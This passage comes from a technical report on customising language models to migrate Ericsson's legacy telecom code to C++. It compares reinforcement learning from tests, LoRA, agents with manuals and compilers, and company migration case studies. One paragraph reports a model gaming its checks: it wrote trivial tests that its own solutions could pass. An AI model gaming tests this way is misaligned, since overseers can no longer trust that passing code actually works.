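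Preference training is poorly suited to finding errors in how a program behaves. The faulty translation, which omits `idle.pop_front()`, is shorter and looks tidier than the correct one, so a reward model that never runs the code might well score it higher.

### Reinforcement learning from tests

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several translations of the same code. A program compiles them, runs tests and gives each a score, called the reward. Training then makes higher-scoring translations more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. This stage needs tests but no correct translation to copy.

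In the Q project, the model wrote four answers to each problem. The researchers tried several rewards, among them the share of tests passed and a bonus of 2 points for passing all of them. With five tests and both rewards combined, four translations of the invented snippet might score as follows:

| Translation | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a function that does not exist | Does not compile | 0 |
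| Leaves the channel on the list and holds it for 30 seconds | Passes 2 of 5 tests | 0.4 |
| Removes the channel but holds it for 30 seconds | Passes 3 of 5 tests | 0.6 |
| Correct | Passes 5 of 5 tests | 3.0 |

The Q project's method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's score with the group average, here 1.0, so training would raise the probability of the correct translation and lower that of the other three. If all four had failed to compile, their scores would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from them. The stage therefore works best on a model that can already solve some of the problems. The smaller Q models made little progress with it, and Mistral removes very easy and very hard problems when it trains its own Ministral models this way.

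The model learns whatever passes the tests, including mistakes that the tests miss. If a test takes only one channel and doesn't check the list afterwards, a translation without `idle.pop_front()` gets a full score. The problem was worse when the Q researchers, building their dataset, let a model write both the solutions and the tests, because it produced trivial tests that its solutions could pass. They then had it write the tests separately and required each solution to pass several of them. For baseband code, Ericsson would also need to include running time in the reward.

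### Training fewer weights with LoRA

Engineers can run these stages on all of a model's weights or on a small set of added weights, and Mistral AI offers both. Training all the weights takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store several numbers for each one. Chargeishvili puts the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged. Most of them sit in large matrices, such as one of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, which is a typical size for a model with 8 billion parameters. To change such a matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller ones, multiplied by a fixed constant $s$:

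$$W' = W + sBA$$

$B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, where $r$ is called the rank. The original matrix has 16,777,216 weights. LoRA instead trains 2,097,152 weights at rank 256 (12.5% as many) or 131,072 at rank 16 (0.8%).

A lower rank saves memory but restricts what the training can change. Rank 16 may be enough to teach the model to multiply every `HOLD` value by ten, but not to teach it a language with thousands of library functions. Kini and colleagues rejected LoRA for their trillion tokens because they thought it lacked the capacity. Krishna and colleagues used rank 256 for Ericsson's test code. Chargeishvili used rank 16 and also compressed the frozen weights to four bits each, a combination known as QLoRA. Training took about 35 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, so a company can try out a small customised model cheaply.

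### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that trains only on new material can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model uses many of the same weights for the old telecom language and for C++, so training only on the old language can make its C++ worse. The loss does not rise when this happens, because the training text contains no C++, so nothing in the training prevents it. This would make the model a poor translator, since it has to write good C++ as well as read the old code.

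After Google's first attempt at continued pretraining, Gemini's score on a test of writing code from plain-language requests fell from 74.6% to 36.3%. Kini and colleagues then mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the new data, a technique known as replay. With replay, any change to the model that harms its older abilities raises the loss, and the training program corrects for it. They also started from a version of Gemini saved before its pretraining had finished. With both changes in method, the score recovered to 70.3%. They did not report how much each contributed.

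HTX and Mistral also used replay, which made up roughly 10% of their supervised fine-tuning data. A model's maker normally keeps the original training data and the unfinished versions of the model to itself. A company that customises downloaded weights by itself has to use public code and text instead, so Ericsson has a practical reason to do this work with Mistral. Forge also tracks chosen benchmarks during training to show whether the model is getting worse at them.

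LoRA limits forgetting as well, because it changes less of the model. Chargeishvili's model lost at most 2.6 percentage points on three general tests.

Narrow training data can cause a different problem in models like Mistral Large 4, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models have many groups of parameters, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Google's internal data was so uniform that the router overloaded certain experts and the model failed to process some tokens. Scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through training, and the researchers had to change the routing. Ericsson could have the same problem if it moves its translator to a model based on Large 4.

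### Supplying a manual and a compiler instead

Ericsson could also give a strong general model the language manual, some examples and a compiler, without changing its weights. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this approach with Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in 2024. The agent had up to 15 steps to browse and search the manual, run pieces of code and submit solutions for testing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 82% of the code-writing tasks with these tools and 45% without them. In a separate experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the agent solved 74% of the tasks, but only 54% when the researchers removed either code execution or the search tool.

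For the invented snippet, such an agent would look up `HOLD`, find that it counts in ticks, and then search for the length of a tick. Compiling the C++ would not show whether the answer was right, because `30s` and `300ms` both compile. The agent would need parity tests to check that, so Ericsson would have to give it access to the old system or a simulator.

The agent also needs information about the company's modern code. *LegacyTranslate* (2026), a study of translation from the database language PL/SQL to Java, found that almost none of the translated code compiled unless the model had descriptions of the company's own programming interfaces.

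Strong models sometimes do better by writing a program that generates code in an unfamiliar language than by writing that code directly. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents short problems in four deliberately strange languages. In the two hardest to write by hand, the best agents used Python to generate the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem at its highest reasoning setting, while the weakest agent averaged 11%. Written advice about the method hardly helped the weaker agents, but ready-made Python functions did help. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 of 80 problems in one language to solving 64. Ericsson's agents could write a conversion program for routine statements such as `HOLD`, which would translate every one of them by the same rule.

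Giving the model the manual and compiler should work better when the documentation is complete, the old code can still run and the job is too small to justify training. This approach needs no training pairs, and Ericsson could switch to a stronger model as soon as one became available, but the model has to look up the language again for every task. At about 500 tokens a page, 256 pages would fill the input of Codestral 25.08, so a long manual needs a search tool.

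Customisation should work better when the important knowledge is in the code rather than the manual, when there are many good training pairs, and when there is enough work to justify the cost. It also makes more sense for a company that wants to run a modest model on its own machines instead of sending its code to the strongest closed model.

Researchers disagree about which approach is generally better. Shen and colleagues favour the manual and compiler, while *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) argues that a model needs further training to work well with unfamiliar code. Both may be right about the cases they studied. Cangjie is a new language with a current manual and little existing code, whereas a company's private software often has a lot of code and poor documentation. An old in-house language is more likely to resemble such software, which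 favours customising the model, although Ericsson may have maintained its manuals better than most companies.

Ericsson can also combine the two approaches. *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026) studied translation from APL, a compact language from the 1960s, to C#. Fine-tuning helped most when the model also received descriptions of the code and could correct its translations after compiling and running them. Krishna and colleagues likewise gave their fine-tuned model a list of available functions and two similar tests with each request. A customised Codestral could also use a manual and a compiler, and would need to look up less than an uncustomised one.

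## Controlled comparisons of customised and general models

Ericsson had customised a Mistral model before the partnership began. After finding that Mixtral models generated functions that did not exist, Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller of their two models and measured the difference. Researchers at Google, IBM and BMW have since compared customised and general models on their own companies' code, and academic groups have compared them on rare programming languages. Customising helped in nearly all of these experiments, but few of them let the general model use a manual and a compiler and make several attempts.

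### Ericsson's earlier studies

Krishna and colleagues worked with one Java repository that has hundreds of classes and thousands of tests. A typical test is about ten lines long and begins with an English description, such as "Check that power is enabled". The model had to write code to match the description. An outsider would struggle with this because the tests can call tens of thousands of methods in more than 10,000 classes, spread over several repositories.

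A program analysed the source code without running it and recorded which methods each class contains and which ones each test calls. For every new test, the researchers gave the model a list of the methods available to the test's file and two existing tests with similar descriptions. They then fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B with LoRA on inputs of this kind, each followed by the test a developer had written. They did not fine-tune the larger Mixtral 8x22B because it would have taken too much computing power.

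The researchers scored the models with F1, which here compares the methods called in the generated test with those in the developer's version. Suppose the developer's test calls four methods. The model's test calls five, of which three are correct, so it has two wrong calls and one missing:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct}}{2\times\text{correct}+\text{wrong}+\text{missing}}=\frac{2\times 3}{2\times 3+2+1}\approx 0.67$$

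Fine-tuning raised the mean F1 of Mixtral 8x7B from 0.55 to 0.63, close to the 0.66 of Mixtral 8x22B, which is about three times as large. The gain is 8 percentage points, or about 15% of the original score, though the researchers describe it as 8%. The general models evidently also had the method lists and similar tests in their input, since the researchers thought the answers to a bare description were too poor to score. The gain is therefore what fine-tuning added on top of retrieval.

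Scores varied widely from test to test, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for each model, so an engineer would get some nearly perfect tests and some useless ones. An average over many hundreds of tests could still be precise, but the researchers don't give the number of tests or a margin of error. The models did well on tests without conditions but badly on tests with several conditions and calls to Ericsson's own exceptions. They left out many of these exceptions even when the input listed them.

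F1 also doesn't measure logic. If a model swaps the two branches of an `if` statement, the test it generates still calls all the right methods and scores 1.0, but does the wrong thing. This kind of score would be a poor guide to whether translated code works.

For Ericsson, the study is modest evidence that a small model can learn a private library, but it does not show whether one can learn a private programming language, because Mixtral could already write Java. The larger general model also did slightly better without customisation. The two Mixtral models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the models now available to Ericsson.

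An overlapping group at Ericsson decided against fine-tuning for a different task, code review, to avoid the cost of labelled data and computing (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*). They gave general Llama 2 and Code Llama models the function containing a programmer's changes and asked for a short critical review. Experienced developers judged ten of these reviews and made 6 positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative comments.

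Nine developers then used the tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time, but only two used it regularly. Developers complained that some reviews only explained the code, dwelt on irrelevant points or were wrong. The tool found the bugs that the researchers had planted in 15 pieces of code, but these bugs were easy to spot. The report didn't compare the tool with a customised model, so it can't show whether training would have helped. The Llama models it used date from 2023 and are too old for the results to be evidence against current general models.

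### Google's trial with 29,000 developers

Google has run by far the largest test. In September 2025, Kini and colleagues randomly assigned 29,000 developers to the customised Gemini or the ordinary one, without telling them which they had. Nearly all usage involved models based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers mostly used them as agents that planned changes, edited several files and corrected their own work using test results. The researchers analysed seven full working days of data and published the results in May 2026.

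Developers with the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations to get what they asked for, and each turn took 9% less time. They accepted 4.5% more of the suggested blocks of code. The survival rate, the share of accepted code still there when a developer submitted the finished change, was 17% higher. These are relative changes, and Google did not publish the rates themselves. If half the accepted code had survived with the ordinary model, about 58% would have survived with the customised one.

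The trial is convincing because developers were doing their own work and both models ran in the same tools. It also shows that customising can help even when the general model works as an agent and sees test results. The developers reported that the ordinary Gemini took many more turns to get Google's internal build rules and imports right, which is knowledge a general model would lack.

The size of the effect is less certain. Some developers in the control group complained that the model had become worse and looked for ways to get the customised one back. They had evidently used the customised model before, so their habits, and perhaps Google's tools, may have been adapted to it. The customised model was only 4 to 5% better on two of Google's internal benchmarks. The researchers did not report how much working time it saved, and seven days is too short to show whether the code was easier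 to maintain.

They also left a comparison with retrieval outside the paper's scope. They wrote that retrieval gives "quite mixed" results but did not measure how much of the gain a good search of Google's code and documents would have achieved. Ericsson would need this comparison most, because retrieval is cheaper to set up and keep current.

Customising also weakened some of Gemini's general abilities. Its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3% after plain continued pretraining, and to 12.0% with replay and the earlier starting point. On data science tasks, its score fell from 45.8% to 11.9% and 39.0% respectively. This loss would be acceptable in a model that only translates telecom code, as long as its C++ did not get worse, but the same model may not be the best general assistant for engineers.

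Google's trial is good evidence that training a model on private engineering knowledge is worthwhile when there is a lot of it. It is weaker evidence for Ericsson's translation project, because Google had a trillion tokens and started from its own unfinished model, and much of what Gemini had to learn concerned private libraries rather than an unknown language.

### Private code at IBM and BMW

IBM's experiment was on a scale that Ericsson could more easily match. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a database product with 13 million lines of C and C++ and a Java product with 1.3 million lines. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to complete code at the programmer's cursor. For the retrieval version, they left the model unchanged and added three or five similar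 pieces of company code to its input.

They measured how many single-character edits would turn the model's output into the code the developer wanted. The following results are for IBM's Granite model on the database product, and are based only on the opening part of the output that came closest to that code.

| Code to complete | Original model | With retrieval | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a function call | 84 | 82 | 42 |
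| Logging calls | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Function bodies | 404 | 338 | 321 |
| `for` loop bodies | 284 | 301 | 238 |
| `if` bodies | 188 | 194 | 229 |
| `else` bodies | 186 | 171 | 189 |

Fine-tuning helped most with function calls and logging, where programmers follow company conventions. It did not help with `if` and `else` bodies, whose contents depend more on what the programmer is trying to do. But the researchers had only 13 or 14 examples of each, so chance could explain the small differences.

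When the researchers counted the whole output, fine-tuning seemed to help far more. The edits for a function call fell from 9,834 to 45, mainly because the original model kept writing after it had finished the call. A simple program could have removed much of this surplus by cutting off the text at the closing bracket, so the figures in the table are more informative.

Finkler and colleagues also found that they had to keep a whole file out of the training data to test on any part of it. Code within a file was so similar that training on the rest of it made the model's test results better than developers' experience of using it. If Ericsson tests a translator on functions from modules that the model saw in training, it will similarly overestimate how well the model handles the rest of the old code.

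BMW's experiment used a private language, as Ericsson's project does. *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a language that BMW's financial services business uses to describe its products in different markets. A program turns these descriptions into Java and TypeScript. The models were given an instruction in English, such as to add a finance product, and had to change several files at once to carry it out.

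The researchers used 774 examples for training and 105 others for testing. A DeepSeek model with about 7 billion parameters produced exactly the expected files in 37% of cases with no help, 45% when given a summary of the grammar and one example, and 66% after fine-tuning. For a similar Qwen model, the figures were 8%, 17% and 63%. BMW's program accepted 18 of 20 sampled outputs from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, and developers could fix each of the other two by changing one line.

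So fewer than a thousand good examples can teach a small model a narrow task in a private language. But the BMW language describes products and their attributes, whereas old telecom code has to allocate channels, run timers and meet deadlines. Even BMW's developers expected the benefit to shrink as the work got more complicated. They estimated that the model would save 70% or more of the time needed to set up a small market, but only 5–10% for a large one.

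Neither the IBM nor the BMW experiment included a strong general model working as an agent. IBM tried OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a private logging call, but it filled in only three of the required arguments. The fine-tuned Granite filled in all of them with usable values in about a second, while the larger model could take up to 100 seconds. This was one example, and the larger model had only the beginning of the file. Searching the repository would have shown it how other files made the same call.

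### Rare programming languages

Companies rarely let outsiders test models on private programming languages, so academic researchers use new or obscure public ones. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested several ways of teaching models Gleam and MoonBit, two languages with little public code. The table shows how many of 227 hard problems the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs.

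| Help given to the model | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the input | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Continued pretraining | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Continued pretraining, then restored ability to follow instructions | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The researchers applied continued pretraining to the base version of Qwen, which had not been trained to follow instructions. To add that ability, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of Qwen's instruction-following version and added the difference to their own model. This took almost no computing. The resulting model still scored well below the 71% that Qwen's ordinary instruction-following version achieved on the same problems in Python.

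Continued pretraining probably did better than fine-tuning because it could use far more of the available text. For MoonBit, the researchers had 13.7 million tokens of code and documentation, but only 0.5 million tokens of functions with usable descriptions for fine-tuning. At ten tokens a line, 13.7 million tokens is about 1.4 million lines, and a company like Ericsson could plausibly have that much old code. It may have few examples of old code paired with modern translations, in which case training on the raw code first would make sense.

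Chargeishvili fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,633 checked examples for Form, the physics language. The model scored 97.7% on 664 tasks with one right answer. The best large model, GLM-5.2 with 756 billion parameters, scored 75.5% with about three pages of a syntax guide in its input. But these tasks resembled many of the training examples. On 41 tasks from an independent tutorial, the small model solved 15% and GLM-5.2 solved 22%, too small a difference to rank them.

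The mix of training examples also mattered. When Chargeishvili trained only on tasks with a fixed answer, 29% of the model's programs for open-ended tasks ran without errors, compared with 83% after training on a broader mix. If Ericsson trained mostly on simple routines because engineers had migrated those first, its model could do well on them but fail on the harder code that remains.

Both studies gave the general models only one attempt and no compiler. In Giagnorio and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which a compiler would have reported. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. The results therefore show that training a model works better than giving it a few examples or pages of documentation, but not that it works better than using an agent that can compile its code and try again.

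Shen and colleagues did test agents. Their models wrote new code in the Cangjie language and also translated 165 Java programs into it. The table shows the share of translations that passed all the tests.

| Model | No help | Repeated retrieval | Agent with manual and code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 41% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 58% | 76% |

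A small translator fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61%. It beat every general model that had only retrieval and lost to every one that could also run code. Its translations compiled 85% of the time, so about a quarter of all its translations compiled but did the wrong thing. A different fine-tuned model scored 35% on writing new Cangjie code, while the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82%.

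Shen and colleagues prefer agents because of these results, but the comparison was uneven. The general models were far larger and newer than the fine-tuned ones, and the agents could run some of the tests before giving a final answer. A fine-tuned model with a compiler and the same tests might have done much better. The experiment is still good evidence for giving any translator a way to run its code, whether or not the model was specially trained.

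The ranking can also change with the task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), prompting with two retrieved examples beat a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with an F1 of 61.5% against 59.3%. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, did best after fine-tuning. Detecting vulnerabilities is a different task from translating code, but the result shows that fine-tuning a model does not always work better than giving it good examples.

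All of the experiments on rare languages are also limited as evidence about Ericsson, because they mainly tested whether models could write an unfamiliar language. Ericsson's translator only has to read one, which the work on Q suggested is easier. Shen and colleagues also gave models 32 Cangjie programs with a bug in each. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 56% of them, although it could write only 3% of the programs in the code-writing test. Ericsson's general models may therefore need less help than these studies suggest, at least where the meaning of the old code is clear from the code itself.

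### Will the next general model overtake a customised one?

Customising a model takes time, and a better general model may appear before the benefits justify the work. Ericsson's test-code study gives some support for this concern, since a larger Mixtral model matched the fine-tuned one without extra training. In Google's trial, Kini and colleagues compared only models of the Gemini 2.5 generation, although Google had released Gemini 3 by the time they published their results. They did not report whether the ordinary Gemini 3 could beat the customised Gemini 2.5.

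However, a newer model is not always better at a particular rare programming language. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more recent training. In Chargeishvili's Form tests, it solved 68% of the tasks with one right answer, compared with 76% for GLM-5.2. On the tutorial tasks, it wrote many more programs that ran but did not solve more tasks. A company that checked only whether the code ran could mistake GLM-5.3 for the better model.

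The usual reply to the objection is that private knowledge never reaches public training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the Cangjie code-writing tasks with no help, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because its training data included more public Cangjie code and documentation. General models can learn a rare public language this way as their makers collect more data, but they cannot learn Ericsson's internal language unless Ericsson publishes or leaks it. The next general model may reason better and write better C++, but it will still lack private details such as how long a tick lasts in an internal timer function.

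This reply is correct, but it is not enough to prove its supporters' case. A model has to get the private information from somewhere, and an agent can often find it in the manual. The reply is strongest where nobody documented the information, because an agent might have nothing to prompt it to search the code.

Ericsson can also benefit from progress in general models by repeating the training on a newer one. Finkler and colleagues found that different base models sometimes performed about equally well after fine-tuning, which suggests that the training data can matter more than the base model. They also found that the same approach sometimes gave much worse results on a new version of a model, so Ericsson would need time to adjust and test with every upgrade.

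A customised translator is worth building if it saves more work than it requires before the migration ends. If training takes three months and the model then saves a year of engineers' time, Ericsson benefits even if a better general model appears soon afterwards. For a small migration, three months of training could take longer than doing the translation with a general agent.

The amount of training data Ericsson has is therefore important, but the company has not disclosed it. The best public hint is a master's thesis from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025). Linder writes that Ericsson uses its own proprietary programming language and that the real-life problem involves a small dataset. He trained on 5,000 public examples rather than Ericsson's code, so the thesis does not show how well a model can learn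 the company's language.

Models split unfamiliar names into many tokens, which makes private code longer to process and its patterns harder to learn, especially from small datasets. To address this, Linder added 800 tokens for common pieces of code and trained the model to treat each one much as it had treated the sequence it replaced. This worked better than the other ways he tried of adding the tokens, and Ericsson could use it before further training.

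If Ericsson has only a few thousand examples, the BMW and Form experiments are better guides than Google's trial. They suggest that a customised model could handle routine code well but might be unreliable on anything unlike its training data. If Ericsson has millions of lines of old code, it could start with continued pretraining, as the MoonBit experiment did. In either case, a strong general agent with the manual, a compiler and parity tests is now a serious alternative. Ericsson would need to test both on the same unseen modules before concluding that customising was worth the cost.

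## Case reports of legacy code migration

Controlled experiments measure how well a model writes or translates short pieces of code. To replace a working system, a company also has to find all the code that matters, test the new version, review it and put it into service. Most evidence on whether models help with this whole job comes from companies' reports on their own migrations. The report closest to Ericsson's project comes from Mistral.

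### Mistral's Fortran project

Mistral helped a European energy operator move part of a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The simulator had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDF files and comments in the code. The first stage covered the core functions, which made up 40,000 of the program's 300,000 lines. Mistral published its account in September 2026 and did not say whether work on the rest had begun.

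Fortran 77 programs often keep their data in COMMON blocks, areas of memory that any part of the program can read and change. Variable names have at most six letters, and a misspelled name silently creates a new variable. The operator wanted C++ that today's engineers could maintain, with clear names and explicit inputs and outputs. That meant reorganising the program, so nobody could check the new code against the old line by line.

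Mistral therefore built the parity tests before it translated any code. It added routines that save the Fortran program's internal values during a run, and wrote a test framework that loads those values into the C++ version. The two versions had to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the operator's engineers considered critical. Intermediate values help locate a mistake, since a wrong final result could come from anywhere in the program.

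Mistral then used more than a hundred agents to document the code. A parser produced a tree showing which routines call which others. The agents consulted the old PDFs and described the routines, starting with those that call no others and working up the tree. Another agent checked the descriptions at regular intervals and ordered corrections.

Mistral needed three attempts to find a good way of translating the code. In the first, it gave each Fortran routine to one agent and let the agents work unsupervised for a week. The resulting C++ worked, but it was still structured like Fortran, with the same shared memory and jumps from line to line. Parity tests could not have revealed this, because the outputs were right.

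For the second attempt, Mistral formed teams of four agents to plan, write, test and review each module. The code was much better, but the agents would eventually run into a bug, try a few fixes and stall, with nobody to help them.

The third arrangement worked. A person ran the coding, testing and reviewing agents on one module at a time. The agents proposed a C++ design and, after one of the operator's engineers approved it, planned, wrote and tested the code in small tasks. A person reviewed the result and asked for changes until it was good enough to merge into the main program.

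Other research supports two of these choices. *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation* (Ibrahimzada, 2026) found that separate agents for analysis, planning, translation and validation did better than a single agent doing everything. Mistral also kept its modules below about 10,000 lines. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams et al., 2026) cites the benchmark RepoMod-Bench, on which pass rates fell from 91.3% for code bases under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000.

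Mistral did not report how long the project took, how many people worked on it, how often they had to step in to help the agents, or what it cost. The report is good evidence that agents and engineers can migrate a difficult scientific program together, but it doesn't show whether they did it faster or more cheaply than engineers alone would have.

### A parity test step by step

Mistral illustrates its tests with a routine that calculates the density of gas in each cell of the simulated reservoir. The calculation uses a table of known densities:

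$$\rho = \rho_i + s_i\,(p - p_i)$$

Here $p$ is the pressure in the cell and $\rho$ is the density to be found. Row $i$ of the table contains a reference pressure $p_i$, the density $\rho_i$ at that pressure, and the slope $s_i$, which is how much the density rises for each unit of pressure. In the Fortran program, this takes one line:

```
RHOG(IC) = ROG(IV) + DROG(IV)*(P(IC)-PTAB(IV))
```

`IC` is the number of the cell and `IV` is the row of the table. Mistral gives the density from one run, 42.71834, but not the numbers behind it. Suppose that the table row has a reference pressure of 50, a density of 40 and a slope of 0.8, and that the pressure in the cell is 53.397925. The test then has four steps:

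1. An agent adds a line to the Fortran program that saves the value of `RHOG`.
2. The Fortran program runs and calculates 40 + 0.8 × 3.397925 = 42.71834. This becomes the reference value.
3. The test framework gives the same table and pressure to the new C++ function.
4. The framework compares the answer with 42.71834. If the C++ function used a slope of 0.9 by mistake, it would return 43.05813 and fail.

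The old program supplies the correct density, so nobody has to know it in advance. This makes parity tests very useful for systems without tests or reliable documentation.

The test needs a definition of "the same". Two programs can store numbers with different precision or add them in a different order, so the last digits may differ even when both are right. Mistral asked for numerical equality but did not say how many digits had to match. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025) rounded numbers to four decimal places when they compared the outputs of small programs. By that rule, 42.71834 matches 42.71826, which is probably harmless. But 0.00004 also matches 0.00001, although one is four times the other, so engineers have to choose a tolerance for each quantity.

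A bigger problem is that matching outputs prove nothing about inputs that nobody tried. Mistral's example shows this, perhaps unintentionally. In the Fortran routine as printed, `IV` stays the same while the program goes through all the cells, so every cell uses the same row of the table. The C++ version looks up the right row for each pressure. Suppose that the table has a second row, with a reference pressure of 60, a density of 48.5 and a slope of 0.9, and that another cell has a pressure of 65:

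| Pressure in the cell | Fortran | C++ | Parity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.397925 | 42.71834 | 42.71834 | Passes |
| 65 | 52 | 53 | Fails |

A test that used only the first cell would miss the difference. Mistral simplified the code for publication, so the real program may not behave this way. If it does, somebody would have to decide whether the old behaviour was a mistake. The C++ answer looks more sensible, but a parity test uses the old program's output as the correct answer, so a translation that passes every test will reproduce the old program's bugs.

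The comparison also covers only the values that engineers choose to save. An old routine might calculate the density and then change another number in shared memory that a later routine needs. If the C++ function leaves out that change and the test checks only the density, the incomplete translation still passes the test.

### Finding everything that has to change

In some migrations, the new code is easy to write, but finding where it belongs is hard. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 such migrations. Google had stored many identifiers, the numbers that label things such as customers and advertising campaigns, in a 32-bit format that only goes up to about 2.1 billion. It risked running out of numbers, so it had to change the identifiers to 64 bits wherever they appeared. Migrating a single identifier by hand had earlier taken about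 two years.

The paper illustrates the risk with an invented toy shop, whose software uses the leftmost bit of each toy's number to record whether the toy is new. Counting from zero on the right, this is bit 31 in a 32-bit number and bit 63 in a 64-bit number. If a programmer changes the number from 32 to 64 bits but leaves the 31 elsewhere in the code, the program still compiles but gives wrong answers. The old tests may still pass because they use small numbers, so Google had the model add numbers above the 32-bit limit to the tests.

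Every night, a program followed references to the identifier through Google's code, up to five steps away. Fixed rules sorted the locations, and a version of Gemini trained on Google's code edited the files. The system discarded any edit that changed only the spacing, failed to compile or broke a test. A developer reviewed the remaining edits, corrected them where necessary and sent them to the team that owned the code.

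Three developers completed the 39 migrations in a year, in 595 separate changes. The model wrote 36% of these alone and 38% with human corrections, and people wrote the other 26%. It also made 69% of the 93,574 edits, but each edit is a single character. Together, the edits amount to perhaps two or three thousand lines of text, scattered over about 2,100 files. The developers estimated that the system had halved the time needed. That is believable for work that is mainly searching and checking, but it is a poor guide to translating a program into another language. Google has since used its customised Gemini for large migrations too, according to Kini and colleagues.

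An agent that translates a whole function can leave parts of it out. Alves, Politowski and Montandon tested this in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), using shopping-centre management software written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite 12 features totalling about 36,000 lines of code in C#. The agent could compile and correct its own work but got no human help.

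Before the migration, the engineer who maintains the software listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version had to reproduce. The agent got 70% of them right overall, with 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. Migrating all 12 features took the agent about an hour and cost $50.

Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and 6 were faulty code. For example, the old software emailed new purchase requests to the managers who had to approve them, but the new version saved the requests without sending the email. A parity test that compared only the saved requests could have passed. The agent was also more likely to miss rules in the code for on-screen forms than rules in the main classes.

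The researchers could count these omissions because they had the engineer's list. A second engineer, who judged the 160 business rules independently, agreed with the first on 149 of them. Human reviewers and repeated attempts would probably have raised the score, and the researchers say their results don't apply to projects that use them. A company that wants a list like the engineer's needs somebody who understands the old system, and Ericsson may have few such people left.

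Records of a running system can supply part of the missing knowledge. At Bloomberg, Corchero and colleagues used logs to find out which scripts actually ran and which software libraries they loaded, some of which they could not have learned from the source code. They consider the logs essential for one of their two migrations, although they did not measure how it would have gone without them. Logs from live networks could likewise help Ericsson choose realistic inputs for its tests. They would be a poor guide to what Ericsson can leave out, because a routine that has not run for a year may be needed to restart the system after a failure.

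### Fixed rules and human review

The Bloomberg researchers used models as little as they could. One migration moved C++ projects to CMake, a widely used tool for building programs. The old build files had a regular format, so the model (mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5) only extracted information from them, and templates produced the new files. When a template contained an error, one correction fixed it for every project. For the most standardised projects, a conventional program did the whole job.

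The other migration changed how Python programs were packaged. These programs varied too much for templates, so the model wrote the changes itself. As the models improved, the researchers let them write more of the changes but used only fixed rules to check whether each change was correct in both migrations.

Bloomberg's central team then offered the changes to the teams that owned the code. At least two months later, those teams had accepted 34% of the 2,039 C++ changes and rejected 8%. They had accepted 11% of the 294 Python changes and rejected 22%. The rest were still undecided. The pipeline could compile and test the C++ projects before anyone reviewed the changes, but many Python errors would appear only when the program was in use. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the difference, although the C++ teams also had an engineer to help with reviews.

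Neither migration was urgent, so the low acceptance rates partly reflect the teams' other priorities. Some rejected changes were still useful. In 34 of the 51 code repositories where a team had rejected a Python change, the team later did the migration itself, and 14 of those teams reused most of the rejected work.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used AI to move old tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, two versions of a Java testing library. In three months, Google changed 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines, and about 87% of the AI-written code needed no correction. Human review was the bottleneck, so Google limited the number of changes it sent to reviewers each week.

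The same could happen at Ericsson. If a migration takes twelve months and four of them are spent writing code, a model that wrote all of it instantly would still leave eight months of work. Better parity tests might then save more time than a better model.

The table compares the main projects.

| Migration | Size | Starting conditions | Automatic checks | Human work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
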